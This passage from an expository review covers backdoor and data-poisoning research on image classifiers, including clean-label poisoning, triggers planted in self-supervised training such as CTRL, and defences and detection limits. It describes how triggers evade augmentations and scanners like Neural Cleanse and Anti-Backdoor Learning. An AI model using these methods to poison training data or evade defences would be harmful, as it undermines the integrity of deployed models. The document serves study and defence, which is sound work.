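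Another test more clearly distinguishes these misleading patterns from triggers like the red square, which work on almost any picture. The researchers moved the fine detail of a jammed photograph onto a different photograph that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the result the jammed photograph's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The patterns depend on the rest of the photograph, and even cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 photographs out of the jammed group and 873 others into it.

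### Do people respond to these patterns?

The faint patterns may not be completely foreign to human vision. Researchers first tested people on more visible alterations. One experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* used pictures of handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered. People might agree with a network about such a picture simply because they can see what has changed.

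Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller changes. In one experiment, they altered one copy of a photograph towards "cat" and another towards "truck". The photograph showed neither, so a participant might have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Participants could look for as long as they liked. In other rounds, they chose the picture that looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain a tendency to choose correctly in both kinds of round.

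The 389 participants chose the version that the alteration favoured slightly more often than chance. When the change was at most 2 steps out of 255, they chose it 52% of the time (guessing gives 50%), while a network that had not been used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger changes affected people more, but participants made few mistakes when naming what a single altered picture showed, even with a limit of 16 steps.

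Veerabadran and colleagues also compared alterations produced by two types of network. Participants more often chose pictures altered by the type that relies more on shape, whose alterations followed the edges of objects more closely. People may therefore be responding to faint traces of shape rather than to the textures that look like noise.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* is more sceptical. It found that agreement between people and networks varied greatly from picture to picture and depended on which answers people could choose from. Once the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. A rate of 52% is also near chance and takes many participants to detect, so the two sets of results are closer than they first appear. The faint patterns have at most a small influence on what people see, but that influence tends to be in the same direction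 as their effect on networks.

### The same experiment with a trigger

Suppose the relabelling experiment used coloured squares instead of faint patterns. Every picture would get a random new label and a square whose colour matched it, such as red for "frog" and blue for "truck". A network trained on these pictures would learn the colours, because nothing else predicts the labels. Ordinary test pictures have no squares, so the network would score about 10%. With fixed relabelling, it could also learn from the shapes, but it would then call real dogs "frogs" and score close to zero. Nakkiran's specially made alterations gave a similarly low score of 2.5%. The ordinary alterations that Ilyas and colleagues used gave 63.3% with random relabelling and 43.7% with fixed relabelling, because real frogs contain the patterns that the network had learned to call "frog".

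An attacker could exploit this overlap. Nakkiran points out that the fixed relabelling result implies a form of clean-label poisoning. Suppose an attacker adds faint frog patterns to every picture of a dog, alters the other classes in the same way, and leaves all the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures learns to associate frog patterns with the label "dog", so it labels many real frogs as dogs. By this reasoning, the network would give 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures the wrong label the attacker intended.

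The attacker would not need to add anything to the test pictures, as they would with a red square, because pictures of real frogs already have the faint patterns. In unpoisoned data, those patterns help to predict the true label, whereas a planted trigger predicts a label only because an attacker put it there. As with the hospital token in the pneumonia X-rays, predicting the label doesn't show that the patterns are relevant to it.

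## Testing a feature across learning paradigms

Fragile patterns help networks classify real photographs, but a shortcut could too. Li and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test that requires a truly useful feature to help under several learning paradigms. A learning paradigm is a way of training defined by its objective, such as predicting labels or reconstructing hidden image patches. The researchers assume that a backdoor pattern works under only one paradigm.

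### How the test works

The test treats a feature as a filter g that turns a picture x into a picture g(x) containing only that feature. In practice, Li and colleagues used robust and non-robust training sets like those Ilyas and colleagues introduced, in each of which only one type of feature matches the labels. They made both sets for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

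On each set, they trained encoders, networks that turn a picture into an internal representation, in four ways:

- In supervised learning, the network predicts the labels.
- In contrastive learning, the computer makes two randomly altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar representations and to give different pictures different ones.
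- In masked image modelling, the network fills in hidden patches.
- A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures.

Only supervised learning uses labels at this stage. Li and colleagues then froze each encoder, trained a linear probe on the same filtered pictures with their labels, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The usefulness of feature g under paradigm T is

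U(g, T) = max_p E[1(p(f(x)) = y)],

where f is the encoder that T produces from the filtered pictures, p is a linear probe, and 1(…) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Some paradigms give lower accuracy than others even on complete pictures. To allow for this, Li and colleagues divide by U(T), the accuracy of an encoder trained in the same way on the original pictures. The result is the feature's relative usefulness:

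RU(g, T) = U(g, T) / U(T).

Its cross-paradigm relative usefulness is the lowest of these ratios:

CRU(g) = min_T RU(g, T).

For example, non-robust features on CIFAR-10 had a relative usefulness of 0.307 with masked image modelling, 0.433 with contrastive learning, 0.512 with diffusion and 0.914 with supervised learning. Their cross-paradigm score is therefore 0.307. In another experiment, a contrastive encoder correctly classified 78.51% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. If that figure also applies here, the contrastive score of 0.433 means an accuracy of about 34%.

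### The scores

The table shows the relative usefulness that Li and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Features | Masked | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Reported minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
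| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.134 |

On CIFAR-10, non-robust features did slightly better than robust ones under supervised learning and much worse under every other paradigm tested. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and not real features.

The reported minima for Tiny-ImageNet, 0.672 and 0.134, don't match the other entries in their rows, where the lowest scores are 0.691 and 0.074. Correcting them would widen the gap between robust and non-robust features, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the error.

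The ratios also slightly overstate the value of weak features, because they don't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so a worthless feature would still score about 0.13 with the contrastive encoder above. Still, 34% is more than three times the rate of guessing, so non-robust features kept some of their value without labels on CIFAR-10, though they lost most of it.

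Robust features passed this test but failed a similar one for resistance to attack. Li and colleagues trained encoders on a robust version of CIFAR-10 and attacked them by changing each colour value in the images by at most 4 steps out of 255. Accuracy under attack was 3.52% with supervised learning and 0.23% with contrastive learning. The supervised result depends heavily on routine training choices. On another robust set, they found that adding random crops, flips and colour changes during training raised accuracy under attack from 4.27% to 12.76%.

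### Do attacks carry over between paradigms?

If each paradigm has its own shortcuts, an alteration that fools one supervised network should fool other supervised networks but not a contrastive one. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs but poorly between paradigms, even when a supervised and a contrastive network had the same design.

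The separation is not complete, however. Li and colleagues attacked the network that had classified 78.51% of ordinary pictures correctly. An attack aimed directly at its classifications reduced its accuracy to 0.78%, while an attack on the contrastive objective reduced it only to 70.31%. When they simplified the second attack so that it only pushed a picture's representation as far as possible from where it started, accuracy fell to 33.20%. Part of the poor transfer therefore came from the details of the attack, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between paradigms is "not absolute".

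Attacks might also transfer poorly because two networks store the same features in different arrangements. In the small classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues studied, attacks rarely carried over between such networks. Different training objectives might lead to these differences in arrangement.

Crawford and colleagues' method for separating bugs from features can't settle this question, because it compares only networks that learn from labels. A shortcut specific to supervised learning would therefore count as a feature.

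*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) cautiously interprets Li and colleagues' results as a sign that non-robust features may carry over between paradigms less well than robust ones. It lists as an open question which self-supervised tasks and random alterations produce the most robust networks.

### What else could cause a low score?

A feature might score badly because it is faint rather than meaningless. Li and colleagues built the main non-robust sets by altering unrelated photographs, with a limit of 0.5 on the total change. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, each value changes by at most about 2.3 steps out of 255. The robust pictures had no such limit. A non-robust picture labelled "dog" may therefore look exactly like a truck, while a robust one can contain visible parts of a dog.

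Suppose a network learns to fill in hidden patches of these non-robust pictures. Learning what trucks look like lowers its loss a lot, while recording a faint dog pattern hardly lowers it at all. The linear probe then has to predict the label "dog" from a representation that mostly describes a truck. The probe would do badly even if the faint pattern were a real part of every dog.

The encoder might still have learned a lot about real dogs and trucks, since the pictures look almost normal. Training the probe on ordinary pictures with their true labels would show whether it had. Li and colleagues trained their probes on the altered pictures, so a low score could come from the encoder or from the mismatch between the labels and the visible objects.

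Non-robust pictures made from random noise still look like noise, so a network that learns without labels has no visible objects to learn from.

An experiment in their appendix partly answers this objection. The main non-robust sets come from a supervised network, which could favour supervised learning. Li and colleagues therefore made new sets from self-supervised networks, again starting from unrelated photographs, and measured the accuracy of each paradigm on CIFAR-10:

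| Source of the faint patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 22.18% | 41.80% | 14.33% | 11.91% |
| Masked-image network | 14.11% | 9.29% | 32.80% | 21.78% |
| Diffusion model | 12.47% | 9.86% | 18.25% | 39.41% |

Each paradigm learned best from patterns made with a network of its own kind. When the researchers started from noise, the contrastive patterns gave 60.02% with contrastive learning and 18.71% with supervised learning. The patterns from the masked-image network were an exception, working about as well with contrastive learning (21.65%) as with masked image modelling (22.19%). Self-supervised networks can learn from faint patterns, so faintness alone doesn't explain their low scores in the main test.

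These results are good evidence that different paradigms pick up different faint patterns, but they don't show that the patterns are unrelated to the objects. One network might learn a dog's fur and another the outline of its nose, and both would be real features of dogs.

The score also depends on which paradigms the researchers include. With supervised learning alone, non-robust features on CIFAR-10 score 0.914. Adding diffusion lowers the score to 0.512, and adding the other two lowers it to 0.307. Because the score is the minimum across paradigms, another paradigm could lower it further but never raise it. The definition's only guidance for choosing the paradigms is that they should be diverse.

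A meaningful feature can therefore fail the test because a single paradigm ignores it. For example, contrastive learning often trains on copies of images with randomly changed colours, which teaches the network to disregard colour even though it is a sensible way to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one.

How well a model learns a feature also depends on choices within a paradigm. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) reports that a modified form of contrastive learning represented robust features better without significantly affecting how well it learned non-robust ones.

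A meaningless feature could also pass this test. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays is easy to see, so a network might learn to represent it under any of the four paradigms, and a linear probe could then use it to predict the diagnosis. A faint but real sign of cancer in a CT scan might fail, because a network can reconstruct most of the scan without it. The test measures how readily different kinds of training pick up a feature, which is only indirect evidence of whether the feature is relevant.

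### Putting a trigger through the test

Li and colleagues use backdoor triggers to motivate their test, but they don't run it on one in the main text or the appendices. We can roughly predict the result for the coloured squares in the relabelling example, where a red square always goes with "frog" and a blue one with "truck".

In that example, the supervised network would score about 10% on ordinary test pictures, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. The relative usefulness of the squares would therefore be about 0.10, compared with 0.914 for non-robust features under supervised learning. Because the squares would already fail there, testing them under the other paradigms would be unnecessary.

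Suppose the test pictures also have matching squares. The supervised network would classify them almost perfectly. A network that fills in hidden patches would also need to record a square's colour to reconstruct it, so a linear probe could probably recover the label. The squares might then pass the test under several paradigms, even though they have nothing to do with frogs or trucks.

The squares do not behave in either case like a feature that works only under supervised learning. Experiments with real attacks also cast doubt on the assumption that triggers work under only one learning paradigm.

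### Triggers planted without labels

Self-supervised learning has no labels for an attacker to falsify. But if a trigger appears only on pictures of one class, the network can learn to associate the trigger with what those pictures show.

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this on photographs in 100 classes. They added a small coloured patch to half of the training pictures of one target class, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the total. They trained an encoder without labels, then fitted a classifier using a small set of clean, labelled pictures. Finally, they added the patch to the validation pictures and counted how many from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class.

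The table gives averages over ten combinations of target class and patch. With 50 validation pictures in each class, the highest possible count is 4,950.

| Training method | Unpoisoned network | Poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 |
| Masked image modelling | 13 | 82 |
| Solving jigsaw puzzles | 47 | 58 |
| Predicting rotation | 49 | 63 |

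The first three methods compare altered copies of a picture, as contrastive learning does. Their attack success rates were about 9%, 29% and 17%, compared with less than 2% for the other methods. Results varied a lot between classes. With BYOL and "goose" as the target, the count rose from 10 to 2,635, or 53%.

Saha and colleagues suggest that the patch gives the network an easy way to match two copies of a picture, because the patch looks almost the same in both. Since the patch occurs only with the target class, the network learns to associate it with that class. In a control experiment with MoCo v2, they put the patch in only one of the two copies, and the average count fell from 461 to 52.

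On these results, a patch trigger would do badly in a test that scores a feature by its worst result across paradigms, as Li and colleagues would want. But the methods that resisted the attack differed in other ways that may also explain their resistance. The jigsaw and rotation networks classified only about 20% of clean pictures correctly, so they may have learned too little to pick up the patch. For masked image modelling, Saha and colleagues retrained the whole network on clean labelled pictures instead of just adding a classifier, which may have weakened the backdoor.

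A later attack was much more successful. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, designed an attack called CTRL. Its trigger is a faint pattern that covers the whole picture and so survives cropping. They poisoned 1% of the training pictures and reported these attack success rates for three methods that compare altered copies:

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
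|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets, which have 100 classes each. The paper's headline figure of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 required a much stronger trigger at test time than in training. Poisoning barely affected accuracy on clean images.

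On CIFAR-10, a trigger patch placed in random positions succeeded 33% to 53% of the time, while a patch in a fixed corner did no better than guessing. Random cropping often removes the corner, so the two cropped copies of an image seldom both contain the patch. In supervised learning with false labels, however, small corner patches are among the most reliable triggers.

Faint triggers can also fail when they resemble the random alterations used in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, found that invisible triggers designed for supervised learning worked less well in self-supervised learning for this reason. A trigger designed to differ from those alterations was effective and still invisible.

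All these triggers are equally meaningless, so meaning can't explain why some carried over to self-supervised learning and others didn't. That depended on whether they survived the random alterations and stood out from them. The successful attacks refute the assumption that a backdoor pattern can work only with labels, but they don't show that one trigger would pass all four of Li and colleagues' paradigms, because they all used methods that compare altered copies.

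### How contrastive backdoors differ

A trigger can succeed under two learning paradigms for different reasons. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised and contrastive attacks that used the same type of faint trigger. Both attacks poisoned 1% of the training set by adding the trigger to pictures from the target class, and left any labels correct.

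| Dataset | Supervised | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 98.4% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

Neither type of training was consistently more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, two of the three contrastive methods were easier to attack than the supervised network, but on ImageNet-100 all three were much harder to attack.

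The network again learned the poisoned pictures faster than the clean ones with supervised training, but with contrastive training the loss on both fell at about the same pace. This difference affects defences such as Anti-Backdoor Learning, which look for pictures that the network learns unusually fast. On CIFAR-10, the 1% of pictures that this method flagged included 92.8% of the poisoned pictures in the supervised attack but only 2.4% in the contrastive one, compared with the 1% expected from choosing at random.

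Supervised and contrastive networks also differed in their internal representations. A supervised network can give poisoned pictures the same label as ordinary pictures of the target class while keeping the two groups' representations far apart. Contrastive networks mixed them together. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of an ordinary target-class picture were poisoned, and roughly the same share came from the target class itself.

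The 2022 paper on CTRL explains this mixing with a simple model. Suppose the representation of a poisoned picture is a blend, with a share 1 − α from the visible object and a share α from the trigger. Contrastive learning increases the similarity between two copies of the picture. Multiplying the two blends together gives three kinds of terms:

- object with object, weighted by (1 − α)²
- trigger with trigger, weighted by α²
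- object with trigger, weighted by α(1 − α)

The last kind links the trigger to the object. Its weight is 0.25 when the trigger makes up half of the blend, 0.09 at 90%, and zero at 100%. Making the trigger too strong weakens the link because less of the object remains in the blend.

Experiments agreed with this prediction. As Li, Pang and colleagues made the trigger stronger in both training and testing, the contrastive attack's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero, while the supervised attack's rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. In supervised learning, the label links the trigger to the target class, so the network can ignore the object in a poisoned picture.

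The network's mistakes also suggest that it links a trigger planted without labels to the appearance of the target class. In an experiment with 1,000 classes, Saha and colleagues put their patch on pictures of Rottweilers. When the poisoned network mislabeled pictures with the patch, its five most common wrong labels were all dog breeds, including Doberman and Staffordshire bull terrier. When CTRL's target was "truck" but the later task had no "truck" class, the network tended to give labels such as "bus" and "pickup truck".

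A contrastive backdoor is therefore more like an ordinary shortcut than the red square was, because the red square relied on false labels. The patch appeared only on Rottweilers, so the network learned a true fact about its training pictures, much as another network might learn that cows usually stand on grass. That fact is still irrelevant to whether a new picture shows a Rottweiler.

### Defences that first train without labels

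If a trigger depends on false labels, a developer may be able to stop a network from learning it by leaving the labels out at first. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, turned this idea into a defence with three stages:

1. Train an encoder on all the pictures without labels, using contrastive learning.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a classifier on its representations with all the labels, including any false ones.
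3. Keep the labels of the half of the pictures with the lowest loss, discard the other labels, and train the whole network further on both groups.

Suppose a picture of a horse has a red square and the false label "dog". After the first stage, its representation is close to those of other horses, because nothing in the encoder's training has linked the square with dogs. The label therefore looks like a mistake, so the picture has a high loss in the second stage and probably loses its label in the third.

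Huang and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with four attacks. They poisoned 5% of the training set in three of the attacks and 2.5% in the fourth, in which the poisoned images kept their correct labels.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, undefended | Attack success, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 94.92% | 100% | 92.41% | 0.96% |
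| Faint image blended in | 94.14% | 98.25% | 92.18% | 1.73% |
| Slight warping | 94.29% | 98.64% | 91.20% | 0.39% |
| Patch with correct labels | 94.82% | 99.19% | 91.45% | 0.34% |

The defence depended on training the encoder without labels. With a supervised encoder in the first stage and the rest of the defence unchanged, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time. With a self-supervised encoder and only a simple classifier added, the attack succeeded 5.20% of the time, but clean accuracy was just 82.25%. The later stages recovered most of the lost accuracy.

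The results for these triggers support Li and colleagues' intuition, since a pattern that was very powerful with labels had almost no effect when the encoder learned without them. This may partly be because random alterations damaged the trigger. Huang and colleagues used SimCLR, and CTRL later succeeded against this same contrastive method 85.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. CTRL also leaves the poisoned pictures in their true class, so their labels would not look like mistakes. Such an attack could probably get through all three stages.

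Huang and colleagues tested their defence against an attack designed to defeat it, and the attack succeeded only 1.02% of the time. They optimised a trigger so that poisoned pictures would form a separate group in the encoder's representation. CTRL does the opposite by mixing poisoned pictures with the target class, so this experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against it.

Later defences are compared with Huang and colleagues' method. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) keeps the labels and gives the network a separate branch meant to absorb the poisoned pictures early in training. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 75.53% with this method, 68.24% with Huang and colleagues' method and 73.14% with no defence. The researchers also designed triggers to keep the extra branch from learning the poisoned pictures. The attack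 succeeded 99.84% of the time on the network's main branch before the defence and 0.01% of the time after it.

*DEFUSE* (2026) defends an encoder that has already picked up a backdoor during self-supervised training. It uses a generative model to rebuild a picture from the encoder's representation, then checks whether the result matches the original. If a trigger has made the encoder represent a horse as a dog, the rebuilt picture should no longer look like the horse.

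An attacker can weaken this check by altering the picture so that the two versions match better. Under such an attack, the detector had a 0.78 probability of ranking a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Adding random noise to the altered pictures raised this probability to 0.90.

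## Natural features that act like triggers

Any defence against backdoors must distinguish a planted trigger from the ordinary contents of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already there.

Images differ from the data that robust statistics, the study of tampered data, usually deals with. A statistician can often recognise false data points by knowing roughly how the genuine ones are distributed, for example along a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so although a red square on 1% of the pictures looks odd to a person, no known statistical rule marks those pictures as false.

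### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

To show how ordinary a trigger can look, Khaddaj and colleagues added computer-generated hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, and all the labels were correct, so a person checking the training pictures one by one would find nothing false.

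Khaddaj and colleagues also give an example in which nobody has tampered with the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can change an ordinary classifier's answer to "tennis ball". They say that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack. That is debatable, because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball, and the answer is wrong only because ImageNet allows one label per picture.

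In the third example, *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents a scanner for finished models. The scanner searches for a small pattern that makes a model give many different pictures the same label, and it treats a very effective pattern as a sign of a backdoor. In a few clean CIFAR-10 models, it found patterns that switched up to 80% of the test pictures to one label. The patterns shown in the paper switched pictures to "deer" and looked like antlers, which most deer in CIFAR-10 have. Such strong results were rare. Of 20 clean models of one design, two reached 80% and most stayed below 65%.

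A natural feature can also hide a planted trigger. Liu and colleagues trained a network to classify any picture containing a yellow rectangle as an airplane, then ran Neural Cleanse, an older scanner, on it. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse recovered either something like the rectangle (a 60% chance) or what was probably a wing (a 40% chance).

A feature can switch a model's answer like a trigger and still be meaningful. Antlers and wings are parts of the things being labeled, and people also use them to recognize those things, whereas hats have nothing to do with being a cat.

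### A mathematical limit on detection

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related formal result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. A detector must decide whether a training set is clean or partly poisoned, when both are equally likely. It knows exactly how likely every possible example is in clean data, which is far more than any real defender knows. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance.

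If there are M possible examples, where M is large, the training set must contain at least about

√(β · M · ln(1/(2α)))

examples before a detector can keep its error rate down to α in every case. Here β says how much the poisoned data may overlap with the clean data, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose all possible pictures are equally likely in clean data, and an attacker replaces the whole training set with pictures drawn from a secret, randomly chosen 1% of them. No single picture looks unusual, so the only clue is that repeats are more common because there are fewer pictures to draw from. Repeats become likely once the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of possible pictures, as in the birthday problem.

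With β = 0.01 and an error rate of 5%, a table of data with a million possible rows would need a training set of about 150 rows. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7398 possible pictures. The bound on the training set size is then a number with almost 3,700 digits, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures.

This limit applies to universal detectors, which would have to work for every kind of clean data, including pure noise. Photographs are much more restricted. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in particular situations, but conclude that a successful method must assume something about the attacker, explicitly or implicitly.

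### What defenders assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption they depend on, and give a way for each assumption to fail.

Many defenders inspect the network's internal representation, assuming that poisoned and clean pictures form separate groups there. An attacker who knows this can design the poisoned pictures to blend in. In experiments with CTRL, contrastive training mixed the two groups even though the poisoned pictures were not designed to blend in.

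Others assume something about the trigger's shape or size. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that a trigger is much smaller than the features that normally identify a class. In tests by Liu and colleagues on one type of CIFAR-10 network, it found every backdoor when the trigger covered 4% of the picture or less, and none when it covered more than 6%. A hat is large enough to escape this kind of search and wouldn't look suspicious to a person.

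A defence called Inverse Self-Paced Learning assumes that training on poisoned pictures doesn't make a network any better at classifying clean ones. This is plausible for a picture of a horse labelled "dog", but a network can still learn something about dogs from a correctly labelled picture of a dog with a red square added.

Some defences guarantee that no attack below a certain size can change an answer. One such defence splits the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each and lets the networks vote. Each picture an attacker adds lands in one part, so it can affect only one vote. If 100 networks vote 70 to 30 for "horse", the attacker must add at least 20 pictures to change 20 votes and force a tie. The method works well only if the useful features are common enough for every part to contain plenty of examples. Many features that matter for accuracy are rare, so in practice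 the guarantee either covers very few poisoned pictures or comes with a large drop in accuracy.

### Measuring a feature's strength

Because some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, a property tied to the attack's success. A feature is strong if adding one more example of it to the training data greatly changes the model's output on other pictures that have it. For example, they expect a picture of a rare dog breed to have a large effect on how well a model recognises that breed, but one more picture with sky or grass to make little difference.

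The output they measure is the margin, which is the network's score for a picture's recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. For a poisoned picture, the recorded label is the one the attacker chose. If g(k) is the average margin on pictures with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other pictures with it, the feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Khaddaj and colleagues estimated this for a trigger by putting a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, as in the earlier worked example, and training 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. A typical half contained about 250 of the 500 squares, but the number varied by chance, so they could compare networks trained on slightly more squares with networks trained on slightly fewer.

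Suppose we pick one poisoned picture and look only at networks that didn't train on it. Four of them might give these (invented) results:

| Network | Squares in its training half | Margin on the chosen picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | 249 | 2.90 |
| B | 249 | 3.10 |
| C | 250 | 2.95 |
| D | 250 | 3.13 |

The average margin is 3.00 with 249 squares and 3.04 with 250, so the estimated strength at k = 249 is 0.04. Networks A and B trained on the same number of squares, yet their margins differ by 0.20, five times that estimate, so four networks are far too few. Of 100,000 networks, about 3,600 would have exactly 250 squares in their half, and about 1,800 of those would not have trained on the chosen picture. If the margins of single networks typically vary by 0.1, an average over 1,800 of them is accurate to about 0.002.

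In the real experiment, the margin on poisoned pictures rose steadily as the number of squares increased, while the margin on clean pictures stayed flat.

This calculation requires knowing which pictures have the square, which is what a defender wants to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this problem with a linear approximation. For each tested picture, they give every training picture a weight that represents its effect on the margin, and the sum of the weights in a training half predicts the margin. A feature's strength is then the average weight of the training pictures that have it minus the average weight of those that don't, again averaged over the tested pictures. They subtract because every half has the same size, so one more picture with a square means one fewer without. If the averages were 0.041 and 0.001, the strength would again be 0.04.

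The defender can now look for a group of pictures that strongly support one another. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the approximation is accurate enough, the best group of the right size is exactly the poisoned set. Finding the best group would take too long, and the defender doesn't know its size, so the researchers start from random groups of ten different sizes, from 10 to 5,120 pictures, and swap pictures in and out while this improves the group. After 1,000 attempts at each size, they score every picture by how often it ended up in the final groups, giving more credit for small groups. They remove the top 10% and train a new network on the rest.

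### How well the filter works

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Four used false labels, with two kinds of trigger. The other four kept the labels correct, and in two of these the attacker also used Turner and colleagues' method to make the objects harder to recognise. The table shows the percentage of test pictures with the trigger that each network classified correctly. Spectral Signatures is an older defence that looks for unusual activity inside the network.

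| Attack | Poisoned | No defence | Strength filter | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, trigger 1 | 1.5% | 19.90 | 85.06 | 86.15 | 30.99 |
| False labels, trigger 1 | 5% | 12.92 | 83.13 | 85.82 | 13.63 |
| False labels, trigger 2 | 1.5% | 49.57 | 84.11 | 85.57 | 78.22 |
| False labels, trigger 2 | 5% | 10.67 | 83.72 | 85.18 | 13.33 |
| Correct labels, altered objects | 1.5% | 75.58 | 83.72 | 85.89 | 85.41 |
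| Correct labels, altered objects | 5% | 41.89 | 84.79 | 86.11 | 85.60 |
| Correct labels, unaltered objects | 5% | 71.68 | 84.02 | 82.31 | 82.70 |
| Correct labels, unaltered objects | 10% | 52.08 | 84.66 | 71.27 | 71.93 |

In the first attack, the strength filter raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 19.90% to 85.06%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better in six of the eight cases, including two attacks with correct labels, which were supposed to break its assumption. But the strength filter was more consistent, with a worst result of 83.13%, compared with 71.27% for Inverse Self-Paced Learning and 13.33% for Spectral Signatures.

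In the second attack, the trigger at first had almost no measurable strength. Each network was trained on a random half of the data, which contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures. That was enough for the network to learn the trigger, so one more made no difference. Even with the poisoned pictures known, the estimated strengths had only a 61% chance of ranking a random poisoned picture above a random clean one. Khaddaj and colleagues then trained the networks on 30% of the data, which contained about 750 poisoned pictures, and the chance rose to over 99%. The table shows the result of this second attempt, in which they also removed 20% of the training pictures instead of 10%.

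This failure points to a gap in the argument for the assumption. If an attack works, the margin on triggered pictures must rise a lot as the number of poisoned examples goes from zero to all of them. Suppose it rises by 20 over 500 examples, an average of 0.04 each. Then at some point one more example must add at least 0.04. But the steepest rise might come within the first 50 examples, and random halves, with about 250 poisoned examples each, would miss it. A defender who doesn't know how many pictures the attacker poisoned can't be sure which subset size to use.

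### Strong features that belong in the data

The filter removes 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. In the attacks with 1.5% poisoning, only 750 pictures were poisoned, so the filter removed at least 4,250 clean ones. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 pictures of each class, so losing a few does little harm. But if a dataset had only 30 pictures of a rare dog breed, the filter might remove all of them, because the breed's appearance is the kind of feature that Khaddaj and colleagues expect to be strong.

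Their answer is that any feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger itself, so a defender has no reason to single out the planted one. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent attacks, but it doesn't help separate meaningful features from meaningless ones. The breed's appearance is relevant to the label, unlike the red square, and an attacker can't add the breed's appearance to a picture of a horse without putting a dog in the picture. Deciding whether an addition changes what a picture shows takes knowledge of the objects, which a measure of strength doesn't provide.

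All eight experiments used poisoned data, so we don't know what the filter would remove from a clean dataset or how much harm that would do. More generally, Pichler and colleagues observe that researchers almost always test defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often the defences wrongly flag clean models.

Strength can also be low for features that strongly control a model, because it measures the effect of adding more examples, which is small once a network has learned a feature well. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so one more picture of antlers would probably change a network very little. The strength of antlers would then be close to zero, as it was for the trigger with 5% poisoning, even though antler-like patterns could switch most pictures to "deer" in some clean models.

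### Backdoors that nobody planted

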